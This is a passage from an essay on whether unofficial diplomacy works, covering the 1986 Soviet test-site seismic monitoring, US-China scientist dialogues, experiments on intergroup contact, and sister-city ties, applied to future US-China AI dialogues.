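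Cochran needed several attempts to reach anyone in Moscow who could help. In the oral history *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*, Cochran (2026) recalled showing draft letters to Reagan and Gorbachev to Vitaly Churkin, a young diplomat at the Soviet embassy. Churkin insisted that the letters also ask Reagan to join the moratorium, which ended that plan. Cochran then presented the idea at a meeting of American and Soviet scientists in Virginia. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who attended, was about to visit Moscow and discussed the idea with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev.

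Velikhov hosted a workshop in May 1986. On 28 May the NRDC and the academy agreed to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main test site, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). Cochran and the NRDC's chairman had briefed the State Department before they left. Deputy Secretary John Whitehead replied with a letter that reminded them of US policy but neither endorsed the trip nor objected to it, and they took this as permission. Three foundations then gave the project half a million dollars each.

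When the American team arrived in Moscow on 3 July, with 20 tons of equipment on hand, Soviet officials told them they could not go to the area. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) shows from a Central Committee official's papers that the military strongly opposed the project. To satisfy the generals, Velikhov and Cochran agreed that the Americans would turn off their instruments if Soviet tests resumed. The team started setting up its first station on 9 July.

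That same day, the Communist Party's leadership approved the scientists' agreement in writing. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986) instructed the foreign ministry to tell Washington that the Soviet government supported it. Few unofficial dialogues have a dated government document adopting their proposal, let alone one from six weeks later. The resolution also ordered the propaganda department to arrange an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and television coverage of a station, which suggests that the leadership expected a public-relations benefit too.

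Participants differ on how far ahead of his government Velikhov was. Cochran says that Velikhov invited the Americans before he had the permissions he needed and never got all of them. But *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) says that Velikhov told von Hippel as early as October 1985 that the Soviet Union would let foreigners monitor the site. The resolution also accepted the recommendations of a memo dated 25 June, whose signatories included the foreign and defence ministers, so ministers were dealing with the question before the American team arrived in July.

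Gorbachev's circle probably wanted to make the moratorium credible, and the scientists gave them a way to do it that the two governments had not managed to arrange. *Gorbachev Extends Testing Moratorium, Hedges on Summit*, a declassified US analysis, judged that Soviet leaders thought the political benefits of extending the moratorium outweighed the military risks. One of the seismologists chosen for the project told a reporter that he had "a strong suspicion" of motives beyond science, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*, but he still thought the experiments were worth doing.

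In Washington the project influenced Congress more than the administration. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first recording from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House. The House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet moratorium continued, but the measure never became law. Cochran concluded that a demonstration abroad could put an issue on the front page, which scholarly papers could not do.

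### Why testing stopped

The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing ended in February 1987. By September the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. But in the week of the 16th test, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to begin full negotiations on ending nuclear tests.

Other pressures did more to stop the tests. Frank von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, describes how an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas in February 1989. Public anger forced the site to close, and the Soviet Union conducted its last test at its Arctic site in October 1990. Two years later Congress passed a law that suspended American testing for nine months, allowed up to 15 tests after that, and required a permanent halt by the end of September 1996 if other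 countries had stopped.

Von Hippel then had some influence again, this time as an adviser to his own government. In the spring of 1993 the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited him and three other outsiders to hear the weapons laboratories explain why they needed all 15 tests. He and a retired weapons designer, Ray Kidder, doubted the technical case. As von Hippel remembers it, the director of one laboratory then suggested that the laboratories could accept a halt to testing if their funding stayed the same. O'Leary concluded that no tests were necessary, and President Clinton sided with her against his defence secretary, his secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

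The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, but in 1999 the US Senate voted against ratifying it. Opponents still doubted that anyone could verify it, even though the seismic project had been meant to answer that doubt. The treaty has never come into force, and the informal halt to testing has become less secure. In late 2025 President Trump said he wanted to resume testing, although his energy secretary said the United States was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time," according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

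### Looking inside secret sites

Velikhov used the success of the seismic project to open other secret sites. In September 1987 he took members of Congress, journalists and Cochran to an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Pentagon said the radar was meant to direct a battle against incoming missiles, which would have been a serious breach of the ABM Treaty. Cochran's group measured the spacing of the radar's receivers and concluded that its wavelength was too long for that job. The radar still violated the treaty, as the Soviet government admitted in 1989, because it had been built far inland instead of at the border.

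The visitors told Congress and the public something that American intelligence already knew. Hoffman cites a CIA report of June 1986 that correctly identified the radar as an early-warning station and explained that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to save money. The CIA did not release that report until 2000. An unofficial visit can make it harder for some people inside a government to publicly maintain a false belief that is useful to them.

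In February 1987 Velikhov asked the Central Committee to let Americans visit Sary Shagan, a test range where the Pentagon claimed the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. The committee refused within a week. Staff warned that the visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was. Velikhov got the Americans in two years later, and von Hippel found lasers about as powerful as those a factory might buy. By hiding its weakness, the Soviet Union had let Americans believe in a threat that did not exist.

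### Chinese and American scientists

The Chinese government controlled its early Pugwash delegations and used them to pursue its interests, according to research by Gordon Barrett that Evangelista and colleagues discuss. Regular talks with American specialists began much later, in 1988, when the US National Academy of Sciences' committee on arms control started meeting a Chinese group. The committee had been set up in the early 1980s and had already met Soviet scientists. Several of the Chinese participants worked at the institutes that design their country's nuclear weapons, so they knew the subject well but could not speak freely.

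The two groups sometimes used the same word to mean different things. The usual Chinese translation of "deterrence", *weishe*, also suggests intimidating someone into doing what you want. A Chinese official who read that the United States sought to "deter" China could reasonably take it as a threat. In 2008 the groups published an English-Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms, which became a model for the glossary of AI terms that another group of experts later compiled. In 2015 the five official nuclear powers issued a much shorter glossary, with China leading the work. The scientists may have shown officials that such a project was possible, but publishing first does not prove that they did, and there is no sign that either glossary changed a decision about weapons. The scientists' project ended because their glossary was finished, and the academy's talks continued.

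In the mid-1990s, scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began working with Chinese weapons scientists on how to guard and account for nuclear material. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for this work in Beijing. Both governments had approved the collaboration, so it was not purely unofficial, but it depended on specialists who trusted each other's technical judgement.

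In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced nuclear warheads. The Chinese government denied this and said the information was publicly available. In a review from Stanford University, several American scholars also criticised the report's evidence and reasoning. But a separate US intelligence assessment, released that April, concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage. It also attributed China's progress to contacts with foreign scientists, published work and China's own research, and said that nobody could determine how much each source had contributed.

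The laboratories' joint programme stopped, and few officials wanted to defend it when any meeting might later look like a leak. The Cox Report was only one cause of the break. American bombs had also hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade earlier that May, and Beijing suspended official arms-control talks in response. After a gap of several years, the two governments resumed work on nuclear security, continuing the scientists' project in a different form, and in 2016 they opened a joint training centre in Beijing.

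A Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear strategy ran from 2004 to 2019. Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, organised it with the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, a Beijing institute with military ties. The Americans wanted to understand how China would use its nuclear forces in a crisis, and the Chinese often asked whether Washington accepted that China would always be able to retaliate. Some of the American organisers hoped the meetings would lead to regular official talks, but they did not. The dialogue lapsed when the Trump administration withdrew its funding.

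Unofficial talks resumed in Shanghai in March 2024. David Santoro, the American organiser, told Reuters that the Chinese participants said they were convinced China could win a conventional war over Taiwan without using nuclear weapons. If China's leaders share this view, it is useful to know, though alarming if they are mistaken. Four months later, China suspended the official nuclear talks that had begun in late 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

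### What case studies can and cannot prove

People remember these cases, and so choose them, because something important happened afterwards. An arms-control historian who commented on Rani's study raised this objection to its choice of Pugwash. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much unofficial diplomacy can achieve at its best. That is a sensible question for a foundation that can pay for many dialogues and needs only one of them to succeed. But the answer is little help in estimating the chance that any particular dialogue will matter, since nobody has a complete list of those that came to nothing.

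Failures leave fewer traces than successes. Historians know about Velikhov's rejected request because one official kept the papers, and about the lunch with Churkin because Cochran was still telling the story 40 years later. One exception is *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, which examines programmes that looked promising and later faltered. It notes that others have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests for this. If that is right, some dialogues may fail for reasons unrelated to how well their organisers run them.

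Much of the history is written by people who took part in it. Four of Velikhov's American and Soviet colleagues wrote the 2025 appreciation that calls him instrumental in ending the nuclear arms race. They know things no outsider could, but they are also praising a friend and, in part, their own work. Evangelista wrote *Unarmed Forces* to counter the opposite extreme, the view that the Reagan administration alone deserved credit for ending the Cold War.

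The hardest problem is that nobody can observe what Brezhnev would have done if Pugwash had never met, so historians have to argue about it from what they know of his other motives. Records of what Soviet engineers told the leadership about missile defence in the late 1960s would help, because they could show whether the leaders had already given up on the technology. If they had, the scientists' warnings probably made little difference. Case studies are best at showing how influence might work. The Central Committee's resolution is good evidence that a private proposal can become government policy in a few weeks, but case studies cannot show how often this happens.

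### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Some features of the nuclear cases carry over to AI. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than Americans do, as Soviet participants in Pugwash had. They also warn that talks about safety could spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. The members of Congress who supported the Cox Report had a similar worry, as did the Soviet Navy in 1989, when Velikhov let American scientists measure radiation from a warhead on one of its cruisers.

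The first big difference is the role of private companies. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and paid for the laboratories that designed them, so once the Soviet leadership approved the seismic stations, the Americans could set them up. AI companies decide who may examine their models unless a law says otherwise, so a Chinese scientist who persuades an American official that a certain test is necessary may still need a company to agree to it. Company control can also let AI experts act sooner, because a researcher can take an idea from a dialogue straight to her employer without waiting for a treaty.

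AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. More than eight years passed between the Soviet delegation head's scepticism in January 1964 and the ABM Treaty, which is longer than the time since OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020. Nuclear scientists could return to the same argument year after year because the weapons it described still existed. A proposal about a specific AI model may be out of date before it reaches a minister, so a dialogue is more likely to have lasting influence if it works on procedures that would apply to any model, such as how to report an accident.

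Verification is probably the most serious difference. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and the American team could monitor for it from a station about 180 kilometres away without learning how the bomb worked. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Inspectors might monitor large data centres through their power use or their chips, but they would still not know what a model could do or whether its developer had tested it properly. They would need access to the model itself to find out, and its owner has commercial and security reasons to refuse. A developer can also copy a finished model onto other computers, so even an honest inspection of one data centre would not show where else the model was running.

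## Controlled experiments on contact between hostile groups

Unlike historians, experimenters can see what happens without contact, because they can randomly assign who gets it. If they randomly assign football players to mixed-religion or single-religion teams, the two sets of players should be alike on average before the season starts. If the two sets later differ in how they treat people of the other religion, the mixed teams are the likely reason. Researchers have run dozens of such experiments on the contact hypothesis. Most of them test whether ordinary people become friendlier, which is very different from testing whether governments become safer.

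### Two reviews with similar averages

*A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies with more than 250,000 participants in 38 countries. Contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, which lets researchers compare surveys that use different scales. If half of the people without contact would welcome a neighbour from the other group, an effect of this size would raise that share to about 67%. Pettigrew and Tropp also concluded that people became friendlier to the other group as a whole as well as to the members they had met, and that contact helped even without the conditions Allport thought important.

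Only 5% of these studies used an experimental design. Most were surveys, such as one of 3,806 people in four Western European countries in 1988, which found that those who had more contact with immigrants thought better of them. Contact may have made these people more tolerant, or people who were already tolerant may have been more willing to befriend immigrants. The same doubt applies to an American who comes back from China with a good opinion of the country, since she chose to go.

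Paluck, Green and Green (2019) reviewed only the 27 studies that had assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, almost the same as in Pettigrew and Tropp's earlier review, and 24 of the 27 comparisons they could pool favoured contact. But they concluded that "the jury is still out" on contact as a policy tool.

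Paluck and colleagues worried most that larger studies found smaller effects. A study with 20 people in each group needs an effect of roughly 0.6 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, while one with 1,000 in each group needs only about 0.09. If researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, the small studies that get published will mostly be those with large effects, some of them due to luck. When Paluck's team extended the trend to an imaginary study of unlimited size, they got an effect of about zero, though with a wide margin of error. The average effect was 0.016 in the three studies that had published their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

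The studies also left out the sort of people who attend policy dialogues. None of the studies on racial or ethnic prejudice included anyone over 25. Contact worked best against prejudice towards people with disabilities, and without the studies on disability the average effect fell to 0.20.

### Newer experiments and smaller effects

Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, searched three registries where researchers publicly state their main outcomes before analysing their results. He found results for 41 experiments on contact between groups, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries, and counted only those main outcomes. In the 25 experiments that isolated contact from other parts of a programme, such as job training, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which would raise a share of 50% to 54%.

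Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, combined 61 experiments on face-to-face contact, registered or not, and found a larger average effect of 0.29. He also saw signs that researchers were more likely to publish their better results. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.24, and a stricter correction for selective analysis within studies lowered it to 0.17.

| Review | Studies behind the average | Average effect, in standard deviations | A share of 50% would rise to |
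|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515, mostly surveys | 0.43 | 72% |
| Paluck and colleagues | 25 randomised studies with delayed measurement | 0.39 | 70% |
| Clochard, all studies | 61 randomised studies of contact in person | 0.29 | 65% |
| Clochard, registered studies only | Part of the same 61 | 0.15 | 58% |
| Lowe | 25 registered experiments that isolated contact | 0.08 | 54% |

Some of the remaining gap comes from decisions about what to count. For the 13 studies included by both Lowe and an earlier version of Clochard's review, Lowe's method gave an average of 0.04 and Clochard's gave 0.12. Planners of a new exchange should probably expect an effect between the two lowest figures in the table, because registered studies leave less room for selective reporting. Results will also vary from place to place. Lowe's model predicts that about three-quarters of new programmes would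 have a positive effect and the rest would do nothing or make matters worse.

More time together does not always produce a larger effect. In Norway, the army randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of basic training, which gave them over 1,000 hours of contact. Recruits who lived with ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but they were no more likely to say that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In Hungary, researchers used school seating plans to put children of different ethnic groups at the same desk for several hundred hours. The study included more than 2,000 pupils, enough to detect quite a small effect, and found no clear change in friendships or discrimination.

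### Teammates and strangers

The best-known field experiment since the reviews became more cautious is Mousa (2020), *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*. In 2014 the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan overnight. Many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams for two-month leagues and randomly assigned each team either three Muslim players or additional Christian players.

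Contact had a good chance of working in these leagues. Teammates had a common goal, local Christian leaders backed the project, and the Muslim players, like the Christians, had fled the Islamic State. Mousa recorded what the Christian players did as well as what they told her, with data on 183 to 459 of them, depending on the outcome measured.

Behaviour towards other players changed greatly. Half a year after the leagues ended, the share of Christians who trained with Muslims was 49 percentage points higher among those from mixed teams than among those from all-Christian teams. Players from mixed teams were also 26 points more likely to choose a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship award. Some of the training was with old teammates, but 15% of the mixed teams had recruited new Muslim players from other teams or the neighbourhood.

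She could detect no effect on the players' behavior away from football. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, 40 minutes away by car, and Christians from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use it or to come to a mixed social evening. They blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before, although they agreed more strongly that Iraq's religious and ethnic divisions were arbitrary.

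Other experiments also show a gap between teammates and strangers. In studies that measured both, Lowe found that contact had a smaller effect on relations with the other group as a whole than on relations with the people participants met. The difference was 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than the average effect in his review. This estimate is based on only about a dozen comparisons, so its exact size is uncertain. Clochard also found a somewhat weaker effect on the whole group, but in his larger sample it was still clearly positive. Both reviews find that contact most improves relations between the people who meet, but they disagree about how much it improves relations with the rest of the group.

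One possible reason is that people treat a likeable acquaintance as an exception. In half of the experiments that Lowe reviewed, each participant met only one member of the other group. An American who gets on well with one Chinese visitor, particularly one who speaks fluent English and has studied in Boston, could easily decide that the visitor is unlike most people in China. Meeting many people might help, but it leaves less time to befriend each one. Lowe and his colleagues have begun an experiment in India that compares working with one Muslim partner for six days to working with a different partner each day.

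### Mixed classes in Nigeria

In northern Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren randomly assigned low-income Christian and Muslim men to 16 weeks of computer training in religiously mixed classes, the same training in classes with only their own religion, or no training. Comparing all three groups can show whether mixed classes improved relations or unmixed classes worsened them, but few of the experiments in Lowe's review include all three.

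Four to six weeks after the course, the men played games in which they divided real money between themselves and a partner. Men from mixed classes discriminated less against the other religion than men from single-religion classes. But according to Paluck and colleagues, this was because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more than men who had received no training. Scacco and Warren found no change in prejudice from mixing the classes.

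Lowe (2024), in an earlier draft of *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, explains how this could happen without anyone becoming more hostile. Men who had spent 16 weeks in single-religion classes gave more money to both religions than untrained men did, apparently because the time together had made them more generous, but the increase was larger for their own religion. Lowe also averaged six experiments that allowed the same comparison and found no general sign that time spent with one's own group does harm, although the estimate was imprecise.

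If the Nigerian result applied elsewhere, the value of a meeting would depend on what its participants would have done otherwise. Chinese and American students who stay at home will spend more time with their compatriots. A mixed programme might therefore keep their attitudes from hardening, even if surveys taken before and after it showed no improvement.

### Negative results

Contact can also make people less willing to engage with the other group, even when it is carefully planned. In Lebanon, Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) placed Lebanese and Syrian youths in mixed or separate classes for a 12-week programme of psychological and social support. Two weeks after it ended, those from the mixed classes expressed less prejudice, but they were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The Lebanese, the dominant group, accounted for the drop, and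 there were signs that some of them had had bad experiences or felt that their status was under threat. The researchers also tested lessons designed to build empathy, which reduced prejudice modestly and increased support for inclusive policies, without the negative effect on behaviour.

Lowe and three colleagues randomly assigned 412 boys in the Indian state of West Bengal to attend a two-week youth camp or stay at home, then placed the campers in teams that were either half or one-fifth Muslim. Campers whose teams included more boys of the other religion were less willing to play with a stranger from that religion afterwards, by 0.22 standard deviations. Hindus, the dominant group, accounted for the drop. But the camp as a whole improved relations for both Hindus and Muslims, and the boys still had their new friendships a year later. Lectures on an inclusive idea of the nation seem to have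 contributed to the improvement.

Some programmes had no measurable effect. In Afghanistan, Yang-Yang Zhou and Jason Lyall studied job training that gave local people over 300 hours with migrants. Lowe reports that neither attitudes nor behaviour towards migrants had changed eight months later, and the sample was large enough to make the result fairly precise. Seeing more of another group without interacting with them can increase prejudice. Ryan Enos showed this in the United States by sending Spanish speakers to wait at commuter railway stations, where other passengers saw and heard them but did not talk to them.

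Such failures are in the minority. Only 8 of the 209 effects Clochard collected were negative and statistically significant. But in both the Lebanese and Indian cases, the dominant group pulled back. This matters for exchanges between two powerful countries because Americans and Chinese may each regard their own country as the one with status to lose.

### Shared tasks and structured talk

A few researchers have tested Allport's conditions by deliberately varying them. To see whether a common goal matters, Lowe randomly assigned 1,261 Indian men to cricket teams, some of them mixed by caste, or to a group that did not play. He also chose each team's opponents at random, so he could compare playing with men of other castes to playing against them. Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50% more other-caste players for a future match. Playing against other castes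 seemed to have a negative effect, though the estimate was imprecise. A friendly match between two sister cities would have Americans play against Chinese, the arrangement that did worse in Lowe's experiment.

Working together can improve attitudes even when the work goes badly. In a factory in West Bengal, Arkadev Ghosh mixed Hindu and Muslim workers on some production teams and kept other teams all Hindu. Mixing reduced output on tasks where workers had to coordinate constantly, but left it unchanged where they could work more or less alone. Yet it was on the difficult, less productive tasks that Hindus' attitudes to Muslims tended to improve. This slightly supports the use of glossaries and joint crisis exercises, which US-China groups have tried and which also force people to depend on each other. But the factory workers had a foreman, and participants in a dialogue can leave if the work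 becomes too frustrating.

Equal status between participants may affect how long gains in tolerance last. In Mexico, supporters of rival parties worked together online for ten minutes on trivia questions. The researchers told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally towards a reward, and told others that only one partner's would. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but the gain lasted only in the pairs told that their answers counted equally.

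These results appear to conflict with the averages across studies. In Lowe's review, face-to-face programmes that met all of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest, and Clochard found that studies with stronger common goals had smaller effects. Experiments that varied a single condition are better evidence of whether that condition helps, because programmes in different countries differ in many other ways. The evidence suggests that cooperation and equality improve contact but are not enough to make it succeed.

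Structured conversation has a stronger record than simply spending time together. In Florida, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers door to door. Some talked with residents about transgender people and asked them to consider a transgender person's point of view, while others talked about recycling. The conversations about transgender people increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least three months. It was about as large when the canvasser was not transgender. In later experiments, they found effects about half that size, and none from conversations that used only arguments.

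Kelman's Israeli-Palestinian workshops also asked people to see the other side's point of view, so they resembled the Florida conversations more than a shared football season. The comparison is limited because a Florida resident who imagines being transgender is imagining somebody who poses no danger to him. An American official who imagines being a Chinese official may understand Beijing's fears better, but may also see more clearly why Beijing would race to build advanced AI.

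### Contact online

In Lowe's review, the seven online experiments had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than those done in person. In one of the online experiments, Erin Rossiter and Taylor Carlson had Americans discuss the 2020 election by text with a supporter of the other party, while a comparison group wrote an essay on the same subject. Three days later, those who had talked were 0.36 standard deviations less hostile to the other party than those who had written essays.

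Lowe suggests that people may be less anxious typing than talking face to face. He also suggests that online participants may guess what the researcher hopes to hear and answer accordingly. Six of the seven experiments involved supporters of rival parties and the seventh involved religion, so none tested contact between rival countries. Democrats and Republicans share a language and a government, and they don't have to worry about the authorities monitoring their chats.

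Organisers of AI dialogues should be wary of the same courtesy, because a participant who has just enjoyed three days of hospitality will be inclined to say the meeting changed his mind. Across Lowe's experiments, effects were almost a tenth of a standard deviation smaller when researchers measured real behaviour or choices with money at stake than when they asked people how they felt. In the experiments that isolated the effect of contact, that gap was as large as the average effect.

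### From citizens to AI experts

None of these experiments can substitute for a trial of expert dialogue. Their subjects were mostly students, recruits, workers and other citizens who had no role in foreign policy. The groups usually lived in the same country and were divided by religion, ethnicity, caste, party or migration. Only three of Clochard's 61 experiments took place in East Asia or Oceania. Among the studies that Paluck and colleagues reviewed, the closest to an international exchange was a 1972 study that brought students in the United States together with foreign nationals for a weekend and then measured the students' nationalism and "world-mindedness". Neither measure shows what the students expected a foreign government to do.

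That expectation decided the first game described earlier, in which restraint was the better choice only for a state that thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to show restraint. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that officials' estimates of this likelihood average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which puts about one in five above the threshold. If contact raised these estimates as much as it reduced prejudice in Lowe's review, the share above the threshold would rise from 20% to 23%. With the effect that Paluck and colleagues found, it would rise to 33%. Both figures are generous, because nobody has shown that contact changes such estimates at all.

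A few experiments look at whether change spreads beyond the participants, which is the closest they come to the question of transfer. In Nigeria, Christopher Grady and colleagues worked with the aid group Mercy Corps in places where farmers and herders were in conflict. Over 18 months, ten communities set up mixed committees with $27,000 to spend on projects such as boreholes, held public forums and received mediation for their leaders. Five other communities got none of this. According to Lowe, people in the first ten later reported better relations and greater safety, and herders were more likely to visit the farmers' markets, although most residents had not taken part directly. The sample was small, and a new borehole may improve people's mood by itself. In Lebanon, by contrast, Mousa and colleagues found that no change had spread from the young participants to their parents.

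An experiment in Chennai, in southern India, suggests that discussion within one group can greatly change how its members treat another. Duncan Webb asked people to choose workers for a free grocery delivery, and they were 32% less likely to pick a transgender worker than another worker. Those who had first discussed such choices with two neighbours did not discriminate. People who only listened to a discussion changed about as much. Those who favoured transgender workers had tended to speak up more, which helps explain the result. A scientist returning to Beijing or Washington may instead find colleagues readier to voice suspicion than sympathy.

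Whether goodwill toward teammates extends to strangers matters less for experts than for ordinary visitors. A student exchange is meant to change how people see a whole country, but a dialogue can be useful if an American researcher learns that one counterpart in Shanghai is competent and honest, because she would contact him for a technical explanation after an AI accident. At least among footballers and cricketers, contact most reliably improves relations between people who have met. Meeting him would still tell her little about whether his government would let him answer.

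Organisers could test some of this directly. A programme for young AI researchers that had more qualified applicants than places could choose participants by lottery. A year later, it could ask everyone who applied how likely they thought the other country was to honour a limit on AI, and whether they had worked with anyone there. This would be harder with senior participants such as former ministers, because hosts choose them for their influence and would not invite them at random. A typical dialogue is also too small. With 20 people invited and 20 left out, only an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations or more could be distinguished from chance, and few registered experiments on contact have found effects close to that size.

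## Observational studies of sister cities and student exchanges

Cities choose their foreign partners and students choose whether to study abroad, so researchers have to study people who volunteered and may already have liked the other country. These exchanges are still useful to study because they have gone on for decades and a few participants later ran governments.

### How a sister-city tie works

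Sister Cities International is a non-profit that represents the programmes of more than 450 US cities. Its *Establishing a Sister Cities Program Toolkit* (2022) describes the usual American procedure, in which two mayors sign an agreement, each city's council or its equivalent ratifies it, and volunteers then run the exchange. Preparation normally takes one to two years. The idea may come from city hall, or from a teacher or business owner who lobbies the council. Where there are no elections, the highest appointed official signs, under the organisation's *Affiliation Policy* (2018).

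The sums are small. Travellers mostly pay their own way, and the local group uses membership dues and donations to fund gifts, receptions and student scholarships. Some cities also contribute. Cupertino, California, reimburses sister-city groups up to $2,500 a year for hosting four to nine students and up to $5,000 for hosting more, according to the city's *Sister Cities & Friendship Cities*. The city also spent or waived about $68,000 for two sister-city festivals, one Indian and one Japanese.

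Unlike Chinese cities, many American cities use "friendship city" for a looser tie that may later become a sister-city agreement, as Sister Cities International's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. In Cupertino, such a tie lapses after two years unless the city renews it.

The Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries oversees these relationships, organises the national sister-city conferences and has a say in the wording of agreements. Hoover Institution's *State and Local Governments* (2019) describes an American city near the Atlantic coast whose prospective partner insisted in 2018 on a phrase requiring all activities to follow the principles on which the two countries had established diplomatic relations. Some of the Americans feared that Beijing could use the phrase to rule out exchanges with Taiwan, but they were told the association required it, and they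 signed. The association belongs to the united front, the network through which the Communist Party seeks support outside its own ranks. A US intelligence bulletin warned about the association's use of sister cities in 2022, although the State Department still considered the ties useful two years later, according to National Review's *Chinese ‘Friendship’ Group Ramps Up U.S. Outreach with Government Blessing* (2024).

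Kyle Jaros of the University of Notre Dame explains in an article carried by AAU, an association of research universities, that the Constitution gives foreign policy to the federal government but leaves cities and states room for international relationships and even some kinds of agreement. A mayor can invite Chinese engineers to discuss traffic software, but cannot lift an export control, make an AI company open its models to inspection, or speak for the federal government after an accident. States can also restrict what their cities do. Indiana barred new Chinese partnerships in 2024, according to *US-China sister-city project, meant to build bridges, targeted* (Magnier, 2024).

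The United States and China had 238 pairs of sister cities and 50 pairs of sister states and provinces in June 2026, according to Zhu (2026), *Summit calls for enhanced people ties*, a report for the state-run China Daily. American counts are lower. Fox Business' *Republican lawmakers warn China using US 'sister cities' to spy, gain influence* gave 157 city partnerships. Blaze Media's *China’s soft-power trap in your back yard*, a critical article in a conservative outlet, counted just over 100 in Sister Cities International's 2023 directory, which leaves out non-member cities. None of these totals shows how many pairs still exchange visits.

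### Xi Jinping in Muscatine

In 1985 Xi Jinping, then the 31-year-old Communist Party secretary of a rural county in Hebei, led a farming delegation to the small town of Muscatine, Iowa. Hebei had been Iowa's sister province for two years. Xi spent two nights with a local family and came back for tea with his hosts in February 2012, nine months before he took over the party. In 2022, when relations between the two governments were poor, he answered a letter from Sarah Lande, who had helped arrange the first visit. He met the Iowans again in San Francisco in November 2023, and on the same trip announced that China would invite 50,000 young Americans over five years.

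If a personal tie of this kind could change policy, we would expect to see it in Iowa. Terry Branstad, who received Xi as governor in 1985, was the US ambassador to China from 2017 to 2020. During that time the two countries started a trade war, China put a 25% tariff on American soybeans, one of Iowa's main exports, and each government closed one of the other's consulates. Relations might have been worse under an ambassador Xi had never met, but the friendship did not shield even Iowa's farmers from the tariff.

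The visit did give a few private citizens unusual access to China's leader. Norman Cousins had similar access to the Soviet leader in 1963, when he carried Khrushchev's complaint about nuclear inspections back to Kennedy. But Kennedy wanted to hear from Cousins and had a decision to make. Nobody has shown that a letter from Muscatine carried information that either government needed.

People also tell the Muscatine story because the visitor, Xi Jinping, went on to lead China. Many Chinese officials toured American towns in the 1980s, and most of them never came near the top of the party. No host in 1985 could have known which guest would matter, so the case is a reason to keep up many inexpensive contacts rather than evidence that a particular one will prove useful. Xi returned 27 years later as a future leader, and he has taken a hard line on the United States despite his evident fondness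 for the town.

### Hangzhou and San Francisco

Recent national meetings give a fair idea of what sister cities discuss. The seventh China-US Sister Cities Conference took place in Hangzhou from 25 to 27 October 2025. More than 300 people attended, according to China Services Info's *7th China-US Sister Cities Conference opens in Hangzhou* (2025). Zhao's *Local cooperation for a sustainable China-U.S. future* (2025), in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, reported that over 180 of them represented 36 American cities and counties. The forums covered education, urban innovation, sustainable development and examples of successful ties. Participants saw nine projects signed and heard a "Hangzhou Consensus" that urged people in both countries to support sister-city work in difficult times.

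The eighth meeting, in San Francisco on 5 June 2026, drew more than 150 Chinese delegates and 160 Americans from 36 cities. Its three themes were green development and urban governance, culture and tourism, and education and youth. Delegates signed five agreements covering 31 projects. *美中友城大會舊金山登場* (2026), in World Journal, a Chinese-language daily published in the United States, reports that officials from Shanghai, Xianyang and Lishui discussed transport, climate change and urban renewal with American planners. The agreements covered youth exchanges, art and tourism, and one was between a Shaanxi tourism company and an American firm on transporting visitors.

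AI safety was not among the published themes of either meeting, but AI came up in speeches in San Francisco. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, suggested in a video that sister cities extend their cooperation to AI, new energy and humanoid robots. Zhu (2026) reported in *US-China Sister Cities Summit renews pledge to people-to-people ties* that Zhang Jianmin, the consul general, named AI as one of several "emerging frontiers" in his speech. Both men presented AI as a field for joint business or development, and they don't mention accidents or misuse in either account. Someone may have raised such risks in Hangzhou's session on urban innovation, but none of the reports mentions it.

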